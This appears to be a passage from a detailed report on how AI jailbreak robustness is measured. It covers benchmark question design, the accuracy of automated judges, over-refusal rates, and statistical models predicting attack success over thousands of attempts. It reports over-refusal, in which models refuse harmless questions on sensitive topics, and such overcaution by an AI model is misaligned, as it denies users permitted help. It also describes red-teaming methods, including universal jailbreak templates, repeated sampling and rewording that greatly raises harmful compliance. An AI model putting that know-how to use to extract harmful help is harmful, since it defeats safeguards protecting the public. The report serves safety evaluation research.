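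One remedy is to write harder questions and keep them private so that they don't end up in training data. The security company Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the estimate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The test can still distinguish between leading models, but outsiders can't check the quality of the questions.

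### Harm in the wording or in the answer

Some questions are harmful only because of how the user phrases them. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 18,000 responses to questions from six popular sets. They reject questions such as how to clear fingerprints illegally. Without the word "illegally", the question looks innocent, but the answer would be the same. A model that refuses the original question may just be reacting to that word, which an attacker can leave out.

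The GuidedBench team also excluded questions that were too vague to have a clear answer, that included an invented scenario (which the team regards as part of a jailbreak), or that models answered without any attack. They kept 200 of the 1,823 candidates and rewrote most of those 200.

Excluding questions that models already answer ensures that any success comes from the jailbreak, but it also hides subjects that models never learned to refuse. The team partly accounts for this with a separate group of 20 questions on topics that only some companies' models refuse, such as financial advice.

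Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI use two question sets, DeepHarm for technical questions that state no bad intent and Propensity for plainly harmful ones.

To build DeepHarm, the team had a jailbroken DeepSeek model write 15 candidate questions on each of 30 topics. The same model then removed any stated intent from the questions, along with anything that suggested a legitimate use. Three open models rated the candidates because commercial models often refused to. Staff resolved conflicting ratings and chose six questions per topic.

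Two outside specialists then checked each question against three criteria:

- whether the request makes scientific sense
- whether the answer would do harm beyond ordinary dual-use concerns
- whether someone could make the request sound harmless without changing its content

Checking that a question describes something possible matters because a question about something impossible has no useful harmful answer. A model might produce convincing nonsense and appear jailbroken, or correctly explain the error and appear robust. When a question failed any of the specialists' checks, the team revised it using their suggestions. The Propensity questions had no specialist review because the team considered their harm already obvious, but two language models helped the team find duplicates and requests that made no technical sense.

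Using both sets makes the test for a universal jailbreak stricter. Each set supplies half of a domain's questions, so a template that works on every plainly harmful question must also work on half of the technical ones to reach 75%.

The two sets also gave different results without a jailbreak. A few direct questions got harmful help from at least one of the four models, and all of those questions came from DeepHarm. If tested on the Propensity set alone, every model would have had a perfect score.

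Excluding stated intent altogether would be a mistake, though. If someone says they want to hurt a particular person and then asks an ordinary question about that person's daily routine, the stated intent is the main reason to refuse. DeepHarm can't test whether a model refuses in such cases.

### Harmless questions that match the harmful ones

Suppose a model refuses every question that mentions a pathogen. It would score perfectly on both safety and helpfulness in a test that combines harmful questions about pathogens with harmless questions about cooking. If the harmless questions were also about pathogens, its over-refusal rate would be 100%. The harmless questions therefore need to resemble the harmful ones in everything except the harm.

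Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 adversarial prompts for *FORTRESS* on subjects such as terrorism, weapons and financial crime. Scale Labs, their employer, says each prompt has a harmless counterpart. Ri and colleagues used the adversarial *FORTRESS* prompts but took their harmless questions from other sets. Most of their harmful prompts are jailbreak attempts, unlike most of their harmless ones, so a model might partly tell the two apart by style.

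The measured over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless questions are used. With the same judge, GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of a difficult set called OR-Bench-Hard, 7.9% of XSTest and 3.0% of CoCoNot. A developer could truthfully report any of these rates.

FAR.AI's two question sets contain no harmless questions. Claude Fable 5's interface blocked all 360 questions on every try, before the model wrote anything. That could mean Anthropic's monitors are extremely good at detecting harm, or that they block almost anything technical about these subjects. Determining which would require testing matched harmless questions.

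### How many questions are enough

More questions make a result more precise, but each one adds less than the last. Huang and colleagues checked this for GuidedBench with a bootstrap analysis, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the questions and recalculating the result. They found that adding more than 200 questions would do little to narrow the confidence interval for the attack success rate (ASR).

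Basic statistics predicts the same pattern. For independent questions with yes-or-no outcomes, the 95% margin of error is about:

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here p is the ASR and n is the number of questions. At an ASR of 50%, the margin of error is 14 percentage points with 50 questions, 10 with 100, 7 with 200 and 5 with 400. Doubling GuidedBench from 200 to 400 questions would therefore reduce the margin by only about 2 points.

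A set of 200 questions may be enough to measure an overall ASR but far too few to measure it for individual subjects. GuidedBench has 27 questions on financial crime and other harmful ways of making money, 6 on terrorism and 4 on crimes against children. With four questions, a change in one outcome moves the ASR by 25 percentage points.

Near-duplicates also make the formula understate the margin of error. Suppose a set of 200 has only 40 distinct questions, each in five slightly different wordings that always get the same result. The set contains only as much information as 40 questions, so the true margin is about 15 points, not 7. Duplicates also give some subjects unintended extra weight. This is a particular risk when researchers combine existing sets that share material. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed duplicates across the five sets they combined.

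Adding more questions of the same kind does not fix a set that covers the wrong kind. Qwen3-8B's results on AdvBench and FORTRESS are 79 points apart, although each has a margin of error of only 1.5 points.

### Three ways to judge an answer

The simplest judge is a program that looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Huang and colleagues examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that this method was the most common and the most prone to error. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem, though it wasn't intended to. Qwen3-8B gave no recognisable refusal phrase in 70% of its responses to harmful questions, but the average risk of its answers was about a tenth of the maximum. Phrase matching would therefore count most of its responses as failures, even though their content was fairly safe on average.

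Most recent studies use language models as judges, but they ask them different things.

| Judge | What it measures | How it reaches a result |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT's scorer, used by Yamaguchi and colleagues | Refusal, and how specific and convincing the answer is | One score from 0 to 1 |
| Four classifiers, used by Ri and colleagues | Refusal or compliance | A vote |
| Three tests, used by Timm and colleagues | Compliance, relevance and dangerous content | Success only if the response passes all three |

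Suppose a model willingly answers a question about making a toxin but gives only general facts. The StrongREJECT scorer (which shares its name with the question set) would give the answer a fairly low score because it isn't specific. The four classifiers would probably classify it as compliance, making it a successful attack. Under FAR.AI's test for dangerous content, it would count as a failed attack. Developers now train models to give safe partial answers like this, so the judges' results are likely to differ more often.

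A graded score keeps information that a yes-or-no result loses, but its average can be ambiguous. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were fully harmful and half were refusals, or that every answer was moderately harmful. An attacker who needs one complete set of instructions would much prefer the first case.

The four classifiers are separate models from different developers, which should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. When Ri and colleagues need a yes-or-no label, they count a response as a refusal only if at least three of the four classifiers label it as one, so a tie counts as compliance. This rule makes missed refusals more likely than false ones. If each classifier were independently right 90% of the time, the vote would mislabel about 5% of refusals but only 0.4% of compliant answers.

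The paper measures attack success rate (ASR) as the share of its four classifiers that label a response as compliance, so a response that only one classifier labels this way still counts as a quarter of a success. This might explain why the paper's text and table disagree. The text puts GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-Reasoning under 2% on AdvBench and StrongREJECT, but the table gives about 4% on AdvBench and 10% to 11% on StrongREJECT.

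Timm and colleagues have a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, score each response from 0 to 1 on three tests. A successful attack must score at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance to the original request, and 0.5 for the share of expected dangerous content that the response contains. The relevance test matters because a jailbreak can distort a question so much that the model helps with something else. Requiring all three makes false alarms rare but real successes easier to miss. If each test independently missed 9% of successes, the three together would miss about a quarter.

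The team decided what dangerous content to expect by extracting the key information from ten answers that the jailbroken DeepSeek model gave to each question. If a more capable model gives a different but equally dangerous answer, the judge could score it too low.

GuidedBench also has a checklist for each question, with an average of 4.3 items that an attacker would need. People wrote the checklists, and six safety experts reviewed them. The judge only checks whether each item appears in the response, which is easier than deciding how harmful the whole response is. Compared with other judging methods, the checklists reduced the variation between three judge models by at least 76%.

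On GuidedBench, the best of ten jailbreak methods had an ASR of about 30%, although some of the methods were reported to exceed 90% on older tests. But GuidedBench defines ASR as the average share of checklist items in the responses, so 30% could mean that nearly every response contained some of the dangerous content. GuidedBench also judged only the first 512 tokens of each response, which could miss items that come later. The older figures were probably too high, but they aren't directly comparable with GuidedBench's.

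### Scoring the chain of thought

All the judges in the table ignore the chain of thought, so a model that works out a detailed plan for a cyberattack and then refuses counts as safe. That may be reasonable if the company hides the chain of thought, but not if users can read it. In the Huawei study by Li and colleagues, slow thinking looked less safe than fast thinking mainly because the study counted harmful chains of thought.

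SafeRBench measures the chain of thought and the answer separately. It has 1,128 harmful questions, balanced across six categories and three levels of severity. GPT-4o divides each chain into short segments and labels each one's function, such as inferring the user's intent, noting that a request breaks a rule or giving harmful content. Gao and colleagues calculate ten measures, including the share of the chain that is harmful, whether the model recognised the user's intent before turning to a safe alternative, and how usable the final answer would be.

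This can separate failures that look the same in the final answer, since one model might never notice the harm while another notices it and helps anyway. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the user's intent in 67% of cases, and its answers scored 52% of the maximum for practical usability. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the safest of the 19 models, recognised the intent in 93% of cases and scored 17% for usability. Gao and colleagues also report that switching thinking on made medium-sized models safer but made larger models' harmful answers more usable, which they attribute to a tendency to always help.

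GPT-4o's labels for the segments matched those of 35 human annotators 89% of the time. The individual measures seem useful, but the overall safety score is less convincing. It gives credit for longer and denser responses, even though a long response can be harmful, and for similar levels of risk in the chain and the answer. On this second measure, a very harmful chain scores about 0.8 when followed by a maximally harmful answer, but only about 0.2 when followed by a completely safe one. A model therefore loses credit on this measure for refusing after a harmful chain.

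### How often FAR.AI's judges are wrong

Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against people. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses, and a second person also labelled a fifth of them. The first and second labellers agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The people and the automated judges initially agreed on 86% of the responses. Staff then relabelled the 84 disputed responses without seeing the earlier verdicts, and sided with the judges on 18 of them.

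| Final result | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and people agree | 534 of 600 | 89.0% |
| Failed attacks that the judges counted as successes | 8 of 354 | 2.3% |
| Successful attacks that the judges missed | 58 of 246 | 23.6% |

Because staff rechecked only the disagreements, the agreement rate could only rise. Rechecking would not have caught a mistake that the judges and the first labeller both made. The labellers were experts in jailbreaking rather than in chemistry or biology, and they checked whether an answer was specific enough to use but didn't check whether it was correct.

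The judges miss far more successes than they invent, so FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. If s is a template's true success rate, m is the share of successes that the judges miss and f is the share of failures that they count as successes, then the measured rate is:

$$s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

A template with a true success rate of 90% would have an expected score of 0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023, or about 69%. It would fall short of the 75% threshold despite being a very effective jailbreak. A template would need a true success rate of about 98% to have an expected score of 75%.

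This calculation assumes that the judges miss successes at the same rate for every template and question. The ten universal biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 suggest otherwise, since a 33% miss rate in biology should have kept even a perfect template's measured success rate at about 67%.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. With 72 questions, a perfect template would pass about 8% of the time, so roughly 120 of the expert's 500 templates would have to be perfect to produce ten passes. The 33% figure could be too high, because it comes from only 60 real successes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%, and at 23% a perfect template would usually pass.

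The most likely explanation is that the judges' errors cluster, perhaps by template. Some templates probably produce clear answers that the judges nearly always recognise, so they would score close to their true rates. Others probably produce answers in a strange format or hidden in a story, and would score far below their true rates. The errors can't cluster only by question, because if the judges always missed successes on the same third of the biological questions, no template could score above 67%.

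The miss rate also depends on how the team chose the 600 responses. For the 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team took about half from attacks that the judges had counted as successes and half from the rest. Human reviewers found that 28% of the responses counted as failures were real successes. If that share held for every template, the judges would miss only about 7% of the real successes of a template they scored at 80% success, but about 72% for one they scored at 10%. So the judges' miss rate is not fixed at 23.6%, and they may miss a much smaller share of the strongest templates' successes than the formula suggests.

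These errors probably don't change the ranking of the models, since the miss rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were similar (23.0% and 24.7%). The other 200 responses came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a successful attack after the recheck. This suggests that attacks rarely worked on those two models, but it can't be used to estimate how many successes the judges would miss on well-defended models.

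### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Some organisations try to rely less on any single test by combining several. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published *Toward a safer future* on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* introduces a Safety Index that covers 56 models and combines five tests. Four are adapted from public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

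The index uses harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm, so a model can't score well by avoiding a whole subject. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals because the harms are serious.

The weight given to refusals in a combined score can decide which of two models ranks higher. Suppose one model is useless because it refuses everything, and another refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. If refusals get two thirds of the weight in an average, the first model scores 67 and the second scores 72. If they get three quarters, the first scores 75 and the second 69. (These weights are invented.) The two separate rates are more informative than the combined score.

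The first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis chose them with industry partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, which also make models. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This makes the scoring less controversial but removes many of the borderline questions on which models are most likely to differ. A high score is weak evidence of how a model handles a request to manipulate someone or find their private information.

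Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their companies' interfaces, with any monitors in place, but runs open models on its own computers without monitors. This matches how someone with bad intentions would use each kind of model, but an open model can therefore rank below a commercial one even if its own refusals are better.

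## Statistical models of failure across questions

Most published attack success rates come from one attempt at each question, or a handful, but an attacker can make thousands. Testing that many attempts is expensive, so researchers use statistical models to predict the result from a smaller test. The prediction depends less on the average chance of success than on how that chance varies between questions, and especially on how many questions are very hard to break. (A question is "broken" here once at least one attempt has produced harmful help.)

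### Why the average is not enough

The basic model treats attempts as independent trials, like tosses of a biased coin. If each attempt at a question has a chance θ of success, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N. Averaging over questions gives:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^N\right]$$

Suppose one model has a 10% chance of giving harmful help on each of two questions, while another has a 20% chance on one question and no chance on the other. Both have an ASR of 10% with one attempt per question. With 50 attempts per question, the ASR is 99.5% for the first model and 50% for the second.

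Real questions vary a great deal in how often they draw harmful help. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT to five chat models 10,000 times each, without any jailbreak. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful help on 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 random samples per question, Llama did so at least once on 74.0% of them and Qwen on 63.9%. Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to only 27.1%. Llama looked safer than Qwen with few samples but less safe after about 1,000.

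### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances for different questions follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}$$

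Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Dividing by B makes the probabilities add up to 1. When α is below 1, the curve rises steeply as the chance of breaking a question approaches zero, which means many questions are very hard to break.

To find the share of questions still unbroken after N attempts, we multiply the curve by (1 − θ)^N and add up over all values of θ. The extra factor merges with the (1 − θ) already in the curve, so the sum is another Beta function with β + N in place of β:

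$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

When N is large, the last fraction is close to N^(−α), which gives:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

The unbroken share therefore follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to a fixed power of N. Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average chance is α/(α+β) = 9.1% and the constant multiplying the power is 1.69.

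| Attempts per question | Beta model, exact | Beta model, large-N formula | Every question at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | not usable | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 89.3% | almost 100% |

The hard questions account for the difference between the Beta columns and the last one. In this distribution, about 30% of questions have less than a 1% chance per attempt, and 12% have less than a 0.1% chance. Making ten times as many attempts only cuts the unbroken share to about 40% of what it was (10^−0.4), so an ASR of 95% takes about 6,600 attempts and 99% takes about 370,000. A smaller α makes the ASR rise more slowly. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

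The last column also applies to an attacker who picks a new question at random for every attempt and will accept any harmful answer. Feng and colleagues show that this attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (β/(α+β))^N, which gives the figures in that column. Variety among questions therefore doesn't slow this attacker, though it does slow one who wants particular answers. An attacker who needs ten particular answers, with chances drawn independently from this distribution, would get all ten only 32% of the time with 1,000 attempts at each.

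### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the statistical model on 159 HarmBench questions, using three automated attacks, two chat models and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they fitted the Beta curve to the number of successes in 100 attempts per question, then predicted the attack success rate with 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

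A simpler method, which uses each question's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns a zero chance of success to a question with no successes in 100 attempts, although the true chance could easily be 0.5%. In one test of GPT-4.1-mini, the actual ASR was 92.6%, while the Beta model predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

The version of the Beta model that did best starts from the measured ASR at the smaller number of attempts, n, and uses the fit only for the slope:

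$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

These predictions are good, but they extrapolate only tenfold beyond the data. Nine of the twelve were too low, which suggests risk may grow a little faster than the power law predicts.

Another common method is to plot the results on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why this goes wrong in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much more precise than others. A power law may also hold only for large N, and then a line fitted to smaller N has the wrong slope. In their tests, some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

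Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, but they use more of the test's attempts on questions with few successes. This makes sense because a question with a 25% chance of success per attempt and one with a 75% chance are both almost certain to produce a success within 100 attempts, so telling them apart does little to improve a prediction for 1,000 attempts.

### Where power laws come from

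Power laws are surprising here because the chance that any single question stays unbroken falls exponentially with repeated attempts, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed both patterns in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench questions. Each question followed an exponential curve, while the average over questions followed a power law for most models.

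They prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of questions near θ = 0 is proportional to θ^(b−1), as it is in the Beta model with b = α. The questions still unbroken after N attempts are roughly those whose chance θ of being broken on a single attempt is below 1/N. In the worked example, about 30% of questions have a chance below 1 in 100, 12% below 1 in 1,000 and 5% below 1 in 10,000. Each share is about 40% of the one before, so the unbroken share also falls to about 40% of its previous value with each tenfold increase in attempts.

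Llama 3 8B was the exception. Attackers broke every question within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no long tail of very hard questions, and its ASR rose faster than any power law. The behaviour at large N therefore depends on the hardest questions:

| Hardest questions | Unbroken share as attempts increase |
|---|---|
| Chances extend towards zero in the way Schaeffer and colleagues describe | Falls as a power law |
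| Some questions have no chance at all | Levels off above zero |
| Every question has at least some minimum chance | Eventually falls exponentially |

Feng and colleagues add a share π of unbreakable questions to the Beta model, so the ASR cannot exceed 1 − π. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that if every question has at least a chance μ of being broken on each attempt, the share still unbroken after N attempts is proportional to N^(−ν)e^(−μN) for large N, where ν depends on how many questions have a chance close to μ.

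A short test can't easily distinguish these cases. A minimum chance of 0.1% per attempt would multiply the unbroken share by about 0.9 after 100 attempts, a drop that is easy to miss, but by 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000.

### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. The September 2026 paper borrows a model from the physics of glassy materials, in which a system escapes from traps of random depth. Each attempt uses a random variation of a harmful question, and the chance that it produces harmful help is:

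$$p = e^{-a - h/T}$$

Here a is the question's barrier, h is an extra barrier that differs between variations, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the language model chooses tokens. With a = 2, h = 3 and T = 1, the chance would be 0.7%. The statistical model caps the chance at 100%.

Averaging over variations gives each question an effective barrier, equal to minus the logarithm of its average chance. Biroli finds that these barriers roughly follow a bell curve. A bell curve has fewer extremely hard questions than the Beta model predicts, so the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts instead of staying fixed. In one experiment, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. A rising exponent might also explain why most of the predictions by Feng and colleagues were too low.

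In tests on two Qwen models, Biroli fitted the trap model to up to 100 variations of each of 400 questions and used it to predict the results for 10,000 variations. The trap model's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the Beta model. The trap model has five parameters and the Beta model has two, but with one answer per variation, the trap model's predictions depend almost entirely on the average barrier and the spread of the barriers. Its extra parameters are therefore probably not the only reason it predicts better.

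The number of questions also limits how far any such model can extrapolate. A finite set always has a hardest question, and once refusals have failed on the others, the result depends on that question alone. For example, if the chances of failure per attempt on three questions are 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the result eventually depends only on the third question.

| Attempts per question | Average unbroken share |
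|---|---|
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.0015% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, the decline is gradual and looks a bit like a power law. After that, only the hardest question matters and the share falls exponentially. A larger set would probably include questions with even lower chances, so its decline would stay gradual for longer. Biroli took random subsets of the 400 questions and found that larger subsets departed from the predicted curve later.

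Predictions for large N depend on very few questions, even before the hardest question dominates. In the worked Beta example, only about 17 of 159 questions would still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts. When Feng and colleagues used 40 questions instead of 159, their average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

Halder and colleagues see the exponential decline as a real effect of strong attacks on weakly protected models, where even the safest question carries some risk. Biroli thinks it could be an artefact of small question sets. Either could be right for a given attack. Testing larger sets would help distinguish them, because the start of the exponential decline should keep moving to higher N if it is an artefact, but stop moving if the risk has a real minimum. Biroli's results on subsets of questions support the artefact explanation for the attack in that study, but Halder and colleagues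 used different attacks.

### Reading a result of zero

Sometimes a test finds no harmful answers at all. If each trial has a chance p of success, the chance of none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate when 1,000 trials produce no successes, but the bound applies only to trials of the same kind. Its meaning therefore depends on how the researchers allocated the 1,000 trials.

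| Test with no successes | What it makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts at one question | A chance above 0.3% on that question |
| One attempt at each of 1,000 random questions | An average chance above 0.3% on questions like these |
| Ten attempts at each of 100 random questions | More than about 3% of such questions always getting harmful help |

The same average chance of harmful help, 0.3% per attempt, can give a persistent attacker very different success rates. If every question has a 0.3% chance, the attack success rate (ASR) with 1,000 attempts is 95%. If 0.3% of questions always get harmful help and the rest never do, the ASR stays at 0.3%.

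Ruling out very rare failures this way takes a huge number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success. Angell and colleagues reduce the work by sampling from a modified, less safe version of the model, then correcting for the change:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, H(x_i)$$

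P and Q are the probabilities that the original and modified models give the answer x, and H is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If half of the modified model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each harmful answer, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

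Questions that nobody tested also pose a risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the worst case among a very large number of queries by extending a line through the ten riskiest queries in a small test. The forecast can therefore change a lot with the choice of test questions.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from 30% of a set of 7,725 questions and found them accurate for the other 70%. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, and the split seems to have been random. If so, most of the other 70% were rewordings of questions in the first 30%, so the result is weak evidence that the method works for new kinds of harm.

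### What cost to jailbreak measures

FAR.AI's cost estimates use the rule of three when its search finds no universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues model an attacker who tries jailbreak inputs in random order, testing each on 8 questions and continuing to 103 only if it works on at least half of the 8. In simplified form, the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak is:

$$\text{cost} = c \cdot k \cdot \frac{V}{W} \cdot R$$

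Here c is the average price of a query, k is the average number of queries per input, V is the number of inputs in the test and W is the number expected to pass both stages. R is at least 1 and raises the cost when successful inputs are close copies of one another. Suppose a query costs $0.05, the attacker spends 20 queries per input, one input in 50 passes both stages and R is 1.5. The expected cost is then 0.05 × 20 × 50 × 1.5 = $75.

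If no input works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with 3, the largest expected number of successes compatible with observing none. With 1,000 inputs, this means an attacker would have to try about 333 on average, which gives the reported lower bound of $14,200.

The $14,200 is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the average an attacker would spend, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of inputs work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100. The figure is also the same for every model and domain without a success, whether or not the attacker skips the 8-question stage. Skipping that stage should matter, since it raises the estimate for chemical questions in Grok 4.5 from $102 to $719. The $14,200 is therefore not an estimate of what it would cost to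 break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ranking of models is more reliable than the dollar figures. Raising the number of questions the attacker uses in the first stage from 3 to 30 increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's median cost across domains from $285 to $979, but Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break at every setting.

### Where the assumptions fail

Attempts at a jailbreak are independent only if each one uses a newly drawn random variation. If a jailbreak has many variations, half of which always work and half of which never do, five attempts with the same randomly chosen variation have a 50% chance of at least one success, while five attempts that each draw a new variation have a 97% chance.

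The same problem arises when a reasoning model's chain of thought determines whether it helps or refuses, as in the identity theft example from Yamaguchi and colleagues. If 40% of chains lead the model to help, sampling five answers from one chain has a 40% chance of producing at least one that helps, while sampling one answer from each of five new chains has a 92% chance.

The experiments on repeated attempts used models without a chain of thought, so nobody has shown that reasoning models have the same distribution of hard questions. GPT-OSS-20B treated most questions very consistently, which suggests that its chance of complying is close to 0 or 1 for many of them. If so, its ASR might rise slowly with more attempts.

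Assuming that the question set is fixed is also a strong assumption, since users can ask for the same thing in different words. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the StrongREJECT questions without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of giving harmful help was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the most effective of 25 rewordings. Picking one of the 25 at random for each attempt would give an average chance of at least 1.8%, or 90 times the original. Many questions that look hard may be hard only in the wording the researchers tested.

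Judge errors add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a question that never elicits harmful help has a 63% chance of counting as broken after 10,000 attempts. Some of the rise that Angell and colleagues found could therefore come from the judge. False alarms also give every question a minimum apparent chance of success, which can produce an exponential decline unrelated to the model.

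Biroli's results show how much the judge can matter. On the same answers from a Qwen model, a looser judge flagged 4.4% as harmful and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. People who checked a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with 14% of the looser judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. The hardest question took about 100 attempts to break under the looser judge, but the trap model predicts about 20,000 under the stricter one. The trap model still extrapolated well with the stricter labels, so its general form doesn't seem to depend on the looser judge's mistakes.

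The models also assume that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use earlier responses, and Biroli's model doesn't cover them either. If the attacker does learn, the chance of success on a question can rise with each attempt, so predictions based on independent trials may be far too low. This may partly explain why repeated rewrites did so much better than single ones in Franco's tests of Claude Fable 5.

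Once a company patches a jailbreak, the jailbreak's old success rates no longer apply. The company can also limit the number of attempts. If it banned accounts after ten attempts at a question, the ASR in the worked Beta example would be 41%, instead of the 89% reached with 1,000 attempts, unless the attacker could open more accounts.
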